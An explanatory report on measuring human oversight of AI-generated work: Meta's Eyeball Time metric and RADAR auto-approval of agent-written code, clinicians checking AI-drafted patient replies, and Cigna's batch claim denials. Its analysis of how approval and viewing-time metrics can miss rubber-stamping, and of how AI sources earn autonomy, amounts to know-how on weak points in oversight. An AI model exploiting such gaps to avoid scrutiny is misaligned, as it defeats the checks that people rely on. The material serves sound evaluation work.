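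The second is to inspect work again when one reviewer has approved many pull requests in a row. This can find missed problems, but a long run is a poor reason to suspect the reviewer. A careful reviewer who rightly approves 95% of pull requests has a 36% chance of approving the next 20 in a row. A careless reviewer can also break a run by leaving a trivial comment. A company should therefore audit some approvals at random as well, and could also audit changes that took many commits (saved steps). Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, within a project, changes with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of a later fix.

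The third is to show reviewers their own approval trend beside later defects. Defects are the right measure to compare with the approval rate, but one person's numbers are usually too small. A reviewer with 17 reviews has only eight or nine in each half, so chance alone can easily move the approval rate by 20 points. Such a reviewer would have approved about six pull requests. At the 4.5% fix rate for agents' code over the full period, about three in four such reviewers would see no defects, even if they had reviewed carelessly. The comparison makes more sense for a whole team, or for the few people who review hundreds of changes.

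Software that monitors reviewers' writing for changes is not yet a good substitute. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* trained a model to recognise comments from the later half of a reviewer's history. When the model labelled a case "late", it was right 64% of the time, compared with 55% for labelling every case "late". A change in writing style also doesn't show that a reviewer has become careless, since they may be reviewing a different part of the project.

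## Meta's measures of code review

Meta records active review time, which is missing from the public GitHub data. In 2022 the company used this measure to guard against rubber-stamping while it tried to speed up code review. By 2026 AI agents were producing so many changes that Meta let software approve some of them without a human reviewer.

### Time In Review and Eyeball Time

Meta calls a proposed code change a diff. In early 2021, Meta found that the median diff spent only a few hours in review, but that the slowest quarter could take as much as a day longer. A company survey showed that engineers became less satisfied with code review as their slowest quarter of diffs took longer. Meta therefore set out to reduce Time In Review at the 75th percentile, the time that a quarter of diffs exceed.

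Time In Review is the total time a diff spends waiting for a reviewer or being reviewed, across all rounds. It excludes the time the author spends revising the code. Reviewers could shorten it by approving diffs without reading them, so Meta added Eyeball Time, the total time reviewers actively spend on a diff, as a guardrail.

Suppose an engineer publishes a diff at 9:00. A reviewer opens it at 13:00, reads for ten minutes and asks for a correction. The author sends a new version at 15:00, and the reviewer opens it at 16:00 and approves it five minutes later. Time In Review is 5 hours 15 minutes, and Eyeball Time is 15 minutes. There are two ways to shorten the review:

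| | Time In Review | Eyeball Time |
|---|---|---|
| Original review | 5 h 15 min | 15 min |
| Reviewer opens each version an hour sooner | 3 h 15 min | 15 min |
| Reviewer approves the first version after one minute | 4 h 1 min | 1 min |

Rubber-stamping saves only 14 minutes of reading but cuts Time In Review by 74 minutes, because it also removes the second round of review. Both changes would look like progress if measured by Time In Review alone, but Eyeball Time distinguishes them.

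### Results of the tools

Meta tested several tools against the two measures. One of them, NudgeBot, sends a chat reminder to likely reviewers when nobody has acted on a diff for 24 hours. DX's *Accelerating Code Reviews With Nudges* describes a 28-day experiment with about 31,000 developers, in which Meta randomised groups of developers who often reviewed each other's work. *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports three more randomised trials of ways to choose a reviewer.

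| Tool | Time In Review | Eyeball Time |
|---|---|---|
| NudgeBot | −6.8% | No significant drop |
| More accurate reviewer suggestions | No significant change | No significant change |
| Suggestions that favour less busy reviewers | No significant change | No significant change |
| A named reviewer for diffs sent only to a team | −11.6% | No significant change |

The last tool worked by countering the bystander effect, in which each member of a group assumes someone else will act. NudgeBot also cut the share of diffs that took more than three days to close by about 12%.

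These are good results, but "no significant change" is a weak test for a guardrail, because a small or noisy trial can easily miss a real drop. Rigby and colleagues also used a strict 99% confidence level, which reduces the risk of claiming a benefit by chance but makes harm easier to overlook. A company could instead decide in advance on the largest drop it would tolerate, say 2%, and release a tool only if the confidence interval rules out anything worse.

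Meta doesn't report Eyeball Time for Next Reviewable Diff, the tool that seems most likely to encourage haste. It offers reviewers another diff as soon as they finish one, an idea Meta took from the way streaming services lead viewers to the next episode. Review actions per day rose by 17% after it launched.

### What Eyeball Time misses

Eyeball Time measures how long a reviewer spends on the review page, but the page can be open while the reviewer isn't paying attention. It also misses work done elsewhere, so a reviewer who spends three minutes on the page and twenty testing the program has an Eyeball Time of three minutes. In the survey in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 239 people were asked to rank eight review activities by the time they took. Running the code locally or trying it out ranked about one place higher for AI-written changes, with an average rank of 4.9, than for human-written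 ones, at 6.0.

The right amount of reading also depends on the diff, since two minutes may be plenty for five lines but far too little for 500. According to Rigby and colleagues, SmartBear, a maker of review software, has compared viewing time with the size of the change since 2006 to detect rubber-stamping. AI can also justify shorter reading. If an AI summary correctly describes a diff as renaming one function in 40 files, the reviewer can check the new name and a few of the files, and rely on tests for the rest. Eyeball Time would then fall without any loss of care, but it would also fall if the summary were wrong and the reviewer trusted it.

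More Eyeball Time isn't always better, either. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes trials of a Meta tool that reads a reviewer's comment and writes a code fix for the author. In the first trial, reviewers saw the fixes too, and their viewing time rose by 6.7%. They felt responsible for checking the AI's code as well as the author's. Meta counted the increase as harm and withdrew the tool, then changed it to hide the fixes from reviewers unless they chose to open them. In the second trial, viewing time did not change significantly, and authors still applied roughly one in ten fixes.

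So Meta treated a fall in viewing time as a warning in one project and a rise as a warning in another. Both decisions were reasonable. In the second project, reviewers spent the extra time on optional suggestions that the author could check, but this also meant that a second person examined AI-written code.

### More code than people can review

Meta's 2022 tools helped reviewers start sooner but couldn't give them much more time to read. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of diffs per developer rose by 51% in a year, and attributes more than 80% of that growth to AI agents. The diffs that people landed, or merged into the shared code, also contained 106% more significant lines on average. If Eyeball Time per diff, the guardrail metric, had stayed level, reviewers would have spent about half as long on each line without the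 metric showing a problem.

The share of diffs that reviewers reach within 24 hours is falling, though the paper gives no figure for the decline. Some large groups have thousands of diffs waiting. Other companies report similar pressure. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

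In 2022, Meta's rule was that "every diff must be reviewed, without exception", and Maddila and colleagues still wrote in 2025 that engineers could not skip review. Meta has since made an exception for changes it considers low-risk.

### How RADAR works

RADAR, short for Risk Aware Diff Auto Review, decides which diffs can land without waiting for a person. Its main steps are:

1. **Eligibility.** RADAR checks who or what wrote the diff. It excludes open-source code, code under financial-reporting controls and anything that requires additional reviews. Human authors need an eligible role and a team that is on call for problems. AI sources need Meta's approval, and many also need a good safety record.
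2. **Risk score.** A model called the Diff Risk Score estimates how likely the diff is to cause an incident, meaning a serious fault in a live product. Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024), in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, explain that Meta trained it on past diffs, including those that had caused severe incidents. By default, only the safest 5% of human-written diffs qualify. The limit is 20% for most AI sources and 50% for those with strong records.
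3. **AI review.** A language model reads the code and looks for safe types of change, such as deleting unused code or adding tests, and for risks, such as logic errors or exposed passwords. It approves the diff only if it finds no risks and rates its own confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher.
4. **Automatic checks.** These follow fixed rules and include tests that run the code.
5. **Landing or human review.** If a diff fails any step, RADAR sends it to a person. An AI-written diff that passes lands after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human author can land a passing diff immediately and have a colleague review it afterwards. If the diff also meets stricter criteria, RADAR waives the later review.

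Meta loosens this process in two ways. When a fixed script makes the same mechanical change in many places, Meta can approve the script once and accept its diffs without a risk score or AI review. Each part of the company can also set its own limits, and one has relaxed them so far that the risk score no longer filters AI-written diffs, leaving the AI reviewer to catch what the score would have stopped.

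### Lower failure rates among safer changes

RADAR had reviewed 535,290 diffs and landed 331,720 of them when Adams and colleagues wrote their paper. Engineers reverted, or undid, RADAR's diffs at one third the rate of other diffs, and their incident rate was one fiftieth as high. These figures show that RADAR can handle a large volume without an obvious disaster, but not that it reviews code as well as people do, because it handles diffs that Meta selected for their low risk.

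The risk score alone could produce a large gap. Adams and colleagues give an example in which flagging the riskiest 10% of diffs catches 60% of those that cause incidents. With 100,000 diffs and 100 incidents, that would give:

| | Diffs | Incidents | Incidents per 10,000 diffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 10% | 10,000 | 60 | 60 |
| Other 90% | 90,000 | 40 | 4.4 |

The incident rate in the safer group is less than one thirteenth of the rate in the riskier group, even if people review both in the same way. RADAR usually takes diffs from a much safer group than the lower 90% and then filters them again, so selection could account for much or even all of the fiftyfold difference.

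The paper gives these rates for all the diffs RADAR reviewed, not just those it landed. A diff that never lands can't cause an incident, so including it lowers the rate. In the extreme case, where all the reverts and incidents came from the 331,720 landed diffs, the revert rate per landed diff would be 1.6 times as high, or a little over half the rate for other diffs instead of a third. The incident rate would be about one thirty-first of the rate for other diffs. Both rates would still be low, but the paper doesn't give the counts needed to calculate them.

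Adams and colleagues acknowledge that Meta didn't assign diffs to RADAR at random. Meta could run a fairer test by sending human reviewers a random half of the diffs that RADAR was ready to approve. If engineers revert 1% of RADAR's diffs and human review would reduce that to 0.8%, a trial would need about 35,000 diffs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. RADAR reviews up to 25,000 diffs a day, so Meta could collect enough quickly, although people would have to review 35,000 extra diffs. Incidents are harder to study because they are rare. If human review halved a rate of 1 in 10,000, the trial would need about 470,000 diffs in each group, more than RADAR had landed in total.

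Adams and colleagues are also too confident in concluding that safety didn't suffer when Meta relaxed the risk limit from the safest 25% of diffs to the safest 50%. They report one revert rate and one incident rate for all 535,290 diffs, rather than separate rates before and after the change. If the extra diffs were more dangerous, the combined rates might not show it. They also give the approval rate after the change, 60.3%, but not the earlier rate, so readers can't tell how much automation Meta gained.

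### A time that fell by "over 330%"

Adams and colleagues also state that RADAR reduces the median time to close a diff by "over 330%", but a time can't fall by more than 100%. DX interprets the figure as 3.3 times faster, which is a reduction of about 70%. It could also mean that human-reviewed diffs take 330% longer than RADAR diffs, or 4.3 times as long, which would be a reduction of about 77%.

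Either would be a large improvement, but selection affects this comparison too, because a diff that deletes unused code is likely to close faster than a new feature, whoever reviews it. The paper reports a smaller reduction of 35% in the time diffs spend waiting for review or under review. It describes its method as comparing changes over time between groups, which can correct for some of the differences between them, but it doesn't publish the full model.

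### How an AI source earns autonomy

Many of RADAR's AI-written diffs come from RACER, a Meta tool that carries out routine coding tasks. Each task has a runbook, a prepared set of instructions for the AI, such as how to remove unused code. Meta lets a runbook's diffs land without human review only if, over the previous 60 days, the runbook had enough landed diffs to judge it, no incidents, a low revert rate and a low human rejection rate.

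Low rejection is a sensible requirement if reviewers are careful, but rubber-stamping would also produce it. That is a real possibility, since the GitHub habituation study found that reviewers approved agents' work more readily as they gained experience. Suppose two runbooks each propose 200 diffs, and reviewers reject only faulty ones:

| | Cleanup runbook | Migration runbook |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty diffs | 5 | 40 |
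| Share of faulty diffs that reviewers catch | 80% | 10% |
| Diffs rejected | 4 | 4 |
| Human rejection rate | 2% | 2% |
| Faulty diffs landed | 1 | 36 |

The runbooks look equally good when judged by rejections. Counting reverts can correct this mistake because reverts depend on what happens after approval. If half of the landed faults lead to a revert within 60 days, the migration runbook will have 18 reverts among 196 landed diffs, or 9%, and should fail. But if the faults are subtle and only one in 20 leads to a revert in that time, it will have about two reverts, or 1%, and may pass.

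A record of no incidents is stronger evidence of safety when it covers more diffs. A runbook that lands ten diffs a day lands 600 in 60 days. If none caused an incident, Meta could be 95% confident only that the true incident rate is below about 1 in 200. A runbook that lands 2,000 a day, the highest limit Meta allows, would land 120,000 in the same period, enough to rule out rates above about 1 in 40,000 with the same confidence. Meta sensibly starts runbooks with low daily limits, though evidence about them then builds up slowly.

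Rejections become even less informative once a runbook has earned autonomy, because its diffs land after a delay unless somebody objects. The rejection rate would probably fall even if the code got worse, which leaves reverts and incidents as almost the only ways to detect a decline. Random audits and seeded tests could restore some of the lost information.

### Reverts and incidents as guardrails

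Anthropic's Claude Code team treats viewing time in the opposite way to Meta in 2022. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) explains that the team tries to minimise the time people spend on reviews and uses reverts and incidents as the guardrail, because bad code takes people time to repair later. If reverts or incidents rise, the team has only moved work from review to repair.

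Between June and September 2026, the team's merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that engineers reverted fell by more than 40%. The lower rate is encouraging, but the number of reverts could still have risen. If 1,000 pull requests with a 5% revert rate became 2,000 with a 3% rate, reverts would rise from 50 to 60. The team also uses earlier testing, several automated reviews and gradual releases, so these figures can't isolate the effect of less human reading.

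Outcome measures, such as reverts and incidents, are harder to satisfy by clicking quickly than approvals or viewing times are, but they are imperfect. An engineer may fix a fault with a new diff instead of reverting the old one, or revert a sound diff as a precaution. When several diffs land close together, it may be unclear which one caused an incident. Code that works but is hard to maintain may cause neither a revert nor an incident for years. DX says review also spreads knowledge through a team, and cites a Microsoft study in which only 14% of review comments concerned defects. A company could lose that knowledge sharing without any change in reverts or incidents.

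Other organisations also route reviews by risk. Vercel, a web-development company, lets an agent review and merge 58% of the pull requests in one of its largest code collections (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, 2026). Average merge time there fell from 29 hours to 10.9 hours. PyTorch, an open-source project for building AI models, is stricter about whose changes qualify. It planned its own version of RADAR only for maintainers who could already approve changes to the files concerned (PyTorch, 2026). That system, GreenLight, is now in use, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026).

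### Attention for the riskiest changes

Meta argues that RADAR lets people give more attention to risky diffs because they no longer have to read the easy ones. Adams and colleagues don't test this or report Eyeball Time. *Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, comes closer to testing it, with a randomised trial of 15,794 diffs from the riskiest 5%. For half of them, Meta assigned an additional expert reviewer and warned authors who tried to land the diff without an expert's approval.

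Reviewers wrote 6% more comments on these diffs, and authors abandoned 13% more of them. The share of diffs whose final version scored below the high-risk limit rose by almost 10%. Eyeball Time rose by only 1%, even though Meta had assigned another reviewer, so either that person added little reading or others read less. The improvement in risk scores may not mean the code became safer, because authors had a reason to lower the score to avoid the extra approval. The trial didn't compare later reverts or incidents.

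If Meta uses Eyeball Time to check whether reviewers are paying more attention, it must account for the diffs that RADAR takes over. Suppose reviewers spend two minutes on each of 60 easy diffs and ten minutes on each of 40 hard ones, an average of 5.2 minutes. RADAR then takes over the easy diffs, and reviewers cut their time on the hard ones to seven minutes. Average Eyeball Time rises from 5.2 to seven minutes, although each remaining diff gets less attention. Meta can avoid this error by comparing diffs with similar risk scores and sizes.

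## Doctors who send AI-drafted replies to patients

The clinician (a doctor, nurse or pharmacist) who checks an AI-drafted reply is often the last person able to catch a mistake. If a message contains a misleading sentence, the patient may follow the advice and leave no record of the error, whereas a faulty code change at Meta may later lead to a revert or an incident that reveals it.

Patients send these messages through portals, secure websites or apps linked to their medical records. The number of messages patients wrote rose by 153% between 2020 and 2025, according to a study summarised in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026). Office visits also rose, so messages don't seem to have replaced them. Several hospitals began testing AI drafts in 2023, hoping to reduce the work of answering.

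### From a patient's question to a reply

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system built into Epic's records software. One AI model classified each message as general, results, medications or paperwork. A second model, GPT-4, wrote a draft using the message, details such as the patient's age and allergies, and the last clinic note. The clinician saw the draft with the message and clicked either "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". A clinician who started with the draft could send it unchanged, edit it, or delete it and write something else.

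| Record | How hospitals calculate it | What a high figure could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Draft use | Clicks on "Start with Draft", divided by replies for which a draft was available | Drafts are useful, or clinicians open them and then delete the text |
| Edit rate | Share of drafts that the clinician changes before sending | Clinicians correct errors, or they dislike the style |
| Reading time | From last opening the message to starting the reply | Careful checking, a long draft or an interruption |
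| Reply time | From starting the reply to sending it | Heavy editing, a difficult question or an interruption |
| Reply length | Words or characters sent | A fuller answer, or padding that nobody removed |

The boundary between reading time and reply time is somewhat arbitrary. One doctor may study the draft before clicking "Start with Draft", while another clicks at once and studies it just as carefully in the editing box. The log counts the first doctor's checking as reading time and the second's as reply time. Garcia and colleagues excluded only times above 3,000 seconds, so a 20-minute phone call could count as reading time or reply time.

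### The first hospital studies

Two studies published in spring 2024 used these logs. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) studied primary care at UC San Diego Health. Of 52 physicians who volunteered, 25 chosen at random got drafts immediately and 27 got them three weeks later. Another 70 physicians who did not volunteer got no drafts and served as a comparison group. The logs covered 10,679 replies.

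Garcia and colleagues studied 162 primary care and gastroenterology clinicians at Stanford for five weeks and compared their times with those from an earlier five-week period. They had no comparison group, but they surveyed clinicians about their workload, which the San Diego study did not measure.

| | UC San Diego | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Draft use | Not reported | 20% |
| Reading time | +21.8% | No significant change (+6.7 seconds) |
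| Reply time | No significant change (−5.9%) | No significant change (+5.1 seconds) |
| Reply length | +17.9% | Not reported |
| Reported task load (0 to 100) | Not measured | Fell from 61 to 47 |

In San Diego, physicians in the first group typically spent 26 seconds reading and 70 seconds replying before they had drafts. The estimated changes imply about six more seconds of reading and four fewer of replying with drafts, though the saving in reply time could easily be chance. Tai-Seale and colleagues suggest that reading took longer because physicians had two texts to read instead of one, and perhaps because they were checking the draft for invented content. Checking would be a healthy reason for the extra time, but it can't be distinguished in the log from simply having more to read.

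Stanford's 20% is the average of the clinicians' individual rates. Clinicians used an average of 8.6 drafts each, out of 59.4 replies that had one available, so the rate across all those replies was only about 14%. Clinical pharmacists in primary care used 44% of their drafts, while doctors and advanced practitioners there used 15%. A low rate isn't necessarily a sign of unhealthy use, since a doctor is right to ignore a poor draft.

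### Less effort without less time

The Stanford clinicians felt less burdened even though the logs showed no time saved. Their reported task load fell by almost a quarter, and their work exhaustion score fell from 1.95 to 1.62 on a scale from 0 to 4. Of the 13 survey comments about time, 12 were positive. Garcia and colleagues suggest that editing may be less tiring than writing even when it takes as long.

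That is plausible, but the drop in task load is surprisingly large for a tool that the average clinician used fewer than nine times in five weeks. Only 73 of the 162 clinicians completed both surveys, and they may have been the keener users. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's novelty, or the knowledge of being studied, may have improved the scores.

An experiment at an Indian eye hospital provides stronger evidence that a less demanding method can take longer. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine eye surgeons to answer questions about cataract surgery in three ways: writing from scratch, editing an AI draft directly, or typing instructions for the AI to revise it. The surgeons rated the third method the least demanding. But when they asked for revisions, an answer took 85 seconds on average, compared with 52 seconds for writing one from scratch.

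The surgeons who gave instructions didn't have to worry about grammar or where to fit a new sentence. This relief is valuable, particularly in a profession with high rates of burnout. But a doctor may also feel less burdened because the draft has already answered the clinical question and the doctor no longer works it out independently. A workload survey can't separate these two causes, so a better score isn't evidence that doctors are checking the drafts well.

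The same gap appears elsewhere. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, published from 2023 to 2025. In real-world pilots, clinicians rarely used the drafts and measured time savings were inconsistent, but many clinicians still felt less burdened.

### Field results from 2025 and 2026

Later studies looked more closely at what clinicians did after choosing to start with a draft. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) followed 100 clinicians in 14 specialties at a Dutch university hospital in Groningen. They started with the draft in 529 of 919 replies, or 58%, almost three times Stanford's rate. But the researchers also scored how many words each draft shared with the message sent, and found a match of at least 10% in only 227 replies. By that standard, drafts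 contributed to about a quarter of all replies.

| Median | Blank reply | Draft, under 10% match | Draft, 10% match or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 34 seconds | 54 seconds | 53 seconds |
| Reply time | 88 seconds | 100 seconds | 74 seconds |
| Total time | 157 seconds | 171 seconds | 153 seconds |
| Words sent | 34 | 37 | 54 |

Clinicians who kept the draft spent 14 seconds less writing than those who started from a blank page, but 19 seconds more reading. The difference in total time was too small to distinguish from zero. Those who opened a draft and kept almost none of it wrote the longest replies and took the most time overall. A dashboard that counted clicks would record these 302 cases as successful use.

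These comparisons don't show how much time a draft would save on the same message, because clinicians chose when to use drafts. They may have used them for routine questions and written their own replies to difficult ones.

The same problem affects a larger study at NYU Langone Health in New York. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal et al., 2025) analysed ten months of logs from 75 healthcare professionals, who used 19.4% of drafts. Better prompts raised the rate from 12% to 20%. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* gives a median response time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, a saving of about 7%.

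The system also wrote drafts for messages that needed no answer. About 80% of messages with a draft received no reply. If clinicians receive 100 messages with drafts, reply to 20 and use the draft in four of those replies, they save 96 seconds in total. Glancing at each of the 96 unused drafts for one second would cancel that saving. A hospital that times only the replies in which clinicians used a draft will miss the time spent on unused drafts.

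*AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) summarises a retrospective study whose headline finding is faster replies with no drop in after-hours work. It also reports that adopting the tool was associated with longer turnaround. Both can be true if clinicians reply faster when they use a draft but more slowly overall. Suppose replies take 60 minutes on average before the tool is introduced. Afterwards, the 20% that use a draft average 50 minutes and the rest average 65, so the overall average rises to 62 minutes.

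Better models may reduce the editing. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), a Dartmouth study, compared AI drafts with experts' answers. The best models cut the expected editing workload by 25% to 26%, according to JUCM, an urgent-care journal. This estimate is based on the text, and the researchers have not yet measured actual editing time, according to Patient Care Online (2026). A draft can also differ from an expert's answer without being wrong, and even a close match can contain a dangerous error.

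### Wrong drafts and the doctors who check them

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) examined how drafts change what doctors tell patients. Six cancer specialists in Boston answered invented patient messages, first unaided and then by editing GPT-4 drafts. In 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), the doctors judged that the draft posed a risk of severe harm, and in one, a risk of death. The harmful drafts were mostly wrong about how urgent the problem was.

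The doctors' own answers averaged 34 words, the drafts 169 and the edited replies 160. The content of the edited replies was also closer to the drafts than to what the same doctors had written unaided. The unaided answers were more likely than the drafts to tell patients to come in for an examination, while the drafts offered more education and advice on self-care. The doctors seem to have adopted some of the AI's judgement along with its wording. They also agreed with each other more when they used drafts, which benefits patients if the drafts are right but can lead many doctors to make the same mistake if they are wrong. The harm figures describe the drafts before editing, so they don't measure how often doctors caught harmful errors.

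Sharma and colleagues cite this study and a 2025 paper on primary care by Biro and colleagues, in *npj Digital Medicine*, as evidence that physicians can rely too heavily on AI drafts. Their own experiment shows how this can happen even when a doctor reads the text. The surgeons directly edited only 34 of 144 drafts (24%). Based on the published averages, they spent about 21 seconds on each draft they left unedited, enough time to read about 60 words. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but he left in advice that they could do so after one because the draft was "not completely wrong".

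This is a form of automation bias, but editing so little did not make the answers worse overall. Other surgeons, who didn't know how each answer had been written, rated the edited drafts as more accurate and complete than answers written from scratch. They flagged seven edited drafts as harmful, compared with 14 answers written from scratch. The comparison involves only nine doctors and one kind of surgery, and no patients rated the answers. It does show that a hospital can't assume unedited drafts are unsafe or that answers doctors write themselves are safe.

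Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, used an AI checker to look for errors in 1,570 drafted replies to real patient messages at Stanford. It found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 that clinicians used and 0.69 among those they discarded. Clinicians therefore tended to choose the better drafts, though the checker still found errors in some of the drafts they used. They were good at avoiding obvious faults, such as the wrong patient's data or an unanswered question.

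Some subtler errors, such as failing to tell a patient when to seek urgent care, were relatively more common in the drafts doctors used. These omissions are hard to spot because nothing written in the draft is wrong. But the evidence for this pattern is thin. The largest increase was 1.1 percentage points, or no more than one or two errors in such a small group. The checker was also unreliable, since its detailed labels fully matched a physician's on only half of 100 test messages.

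Trust may affect how carefully clinicians check AI output. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey of healthcare professionals who use AI to write clinical documents, found that they checked about 70% of the output on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, while those who had seen errors checked more. The survey can't show whether the unchecked 30% was low-risk text that was reasonable to skim, and respondents may misremember how much they check.

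### What an edit rate can show

Three hypothetical doctors each receive 100 drafts, ten of which contain a clinical error. Dr Dahl corrects nine of the errors and adjusts the tone of 21 error-free drafts. Dr Evans adds a friendlier greeting to 30 drafts without reading further. Dr Fox corrects nine errors and changes nothing else.

| | Dr Dahl | Dr Evans | Dr Fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit rate | 30% | 30% | 9% |
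| Wrong drafts edited | 9 | 3 | 9 |
| Errors corrected | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Errors sent to patients | 1 | 10 | 1 |

Dahl and Evans have the same edit rate, but Evans sends ten times as many errors. Three of Evans's ten messages with errors would count as edited, although the error is still in them. The other seven would be unedited because Evans never read them. Fox has the lowest edit rate but is as safe as Dahl, and 90 of the 91 drafts Fox left unedited were correct.

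A reply may also imply more checking than took place. In San Diego, AI-drafted replies ended by default with a line saying that the physician had "reviewed and edited" the message. Unless someone removed the line, a patient would see it even if the physician had changed nothing.

The amount of editing is also a poor measure, because it doesn't reflect how important the changes are. One of Sharma's surgeons noticed that a draft told patients to fast for six hours before cataract surgery, when two hours was enough. In a 50-word draft, replacing "six" with "two" changes 2% of the words, while rewriting a 15-word greeting changes 30% and leaves the wrong advice in place. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues also report "words adjusted", which compares only the lengths of the draft and the sent message, so the surgeon's correction would count as zero.

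The type of edit is more informative. Sharma and colleagues counted 27 corrections of wrong or ambiguous content, 63 deletions of unneeded detail, 43 additions and 9 rewordings, so fewer than one change in five corrected something. A hospital has reason to ask for shorter drafts if its doctors make many deletions, and to check the unedited drafts for similar errors if they make many clinical corrections. Time spent is a poor guide to which edits matter most. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues in which messages about clinical interpretation took the most time each, but edits about scheduling took the most time in total because they were more frequent.

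As with code review, a hospital can learn what clinicians miss by having a colleague recheck a random sample of sent messages, both edited and unedited. It could also run seeded tests like Anthropic's, using invented patients. It would need to check whether each edit removed the planted error, because counting every edit as a catch would credit Dr Evans with three catches.

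## Cigna and the 1.2-second review

At Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, doctors called medical directors sign off on refusals to pay for care on medical grounds. In March 2023 the nonprofit news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported that these doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That average is much easier to interpret than the 26 seconds of reading in hospital logs of AI-drafted replies, which could be careful or careless. Patients who sued Cigna have relied on the 1.2-second figure.

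### How PxDx works

The denials came from a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. A claim carries one code for the test or treatment and another for the patient's condition. Cigna keeps a list of the conditions that justify each procedure, and the software checks the two codes against it. If they match, Cigna can pay automatically. If they don't, the software proposes a denial and sends it to a medical director for approval.

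Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors signed these denials in batches without seeing any patient records. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the list, explained that having a nurse and a doctor examine a claim before denying it could cost a few hundred dollars. Many of the tests cost about as much, so Cigna used to pay for them without review. Batch approval made these claims cheap to deny. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the list would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. Opening every file could have cost more than that. The short review time was therefore part of the design, and training doctors to be more careful would not have changed it.

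One of the denials was for a $350 blood test that had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a physician. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the file and found the test medically necessary, and Cigna paid.

### A hundred hours for 300,000 claims

Reviewing 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours of doctors' time. If doctors had spent three minutes on each claim, the work would have taken 15,000 hours.

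The number of denials limits how long each review could have taken, even without timing data. ProPublica reported that one medical director, Cheryl Dopke, denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. A doctor who spent 21 eight-hour days only on those claims would have had about ten seconds for each. At the reported average of 1.2 seconds, the month's denials would have taken about 20 hours.

According to Cigna's internal scorecards, Dopke denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, and two colleagues denied more than 80,000 and 63,000. If the total of just over 300,000 covers the same two months, these three doctors made almost 90% of the denials, and the 1.2-second average mostly reflects their reviews.

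### Cigna's answer

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It says it built PxDx to speed up payment for routine tests, and that the review happens after treatment, so no patient is refused care. It has also described PxDx as simple code matching, not AI. Healthcare Dive reports that Cigna considers the process standard and similar to those of other insurers.

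Cigna gave more detail in *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which each side summarised its case. Its lawyers wrote that medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant coverage policy and other basic information, and approve the denial if they agree. They said evidence in the case would show that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. They also argued that doctors can work quickly because the coverage policies already contain the medical research.

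Cigna has good grounds for saying that PxDx isn't AI in the modern sense, although PBS News Hour described it as AI. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". That is harder to accept, since a fixed procedure for comparing codes is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of the word. The label makes little difference to the quality of the review, because a doctor can rubber-stamp the output of a lookup table as easily as that of a language model.

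The argument about coverage policies is stronger. If 50 claims pair the same test with the same unsuitable diagnosis, a doctor could reasonably consider the rule once and apply it to all 50. Meta does something similar when it approves a script once and then accepts the changes the script makes. But a doctor who reviews only the rule will miss a patient whose file contains a good reason for an exception. This kind of review may also fall short of what Cigna promised its customers, which became a central issue in court.

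### What the court decided

Six patients brought the California case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, alleging that software rather than doctors decided their claims. The case is a proposed class action, meaning that they want to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied in this way. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled on Cigna's request to dismiss the case in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Two of the three legal claims rest on ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans.

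| Legal claim | Result in March 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cigna wrongly withheld benefits (ERISA) | Dismissed for all six | They didn't identify the plan terms that entitled them to payment |
| Cigna breached its duty to follow the plans (ERISA) | Proceeds for three | The plans allegedly promised decisions by a medical director |
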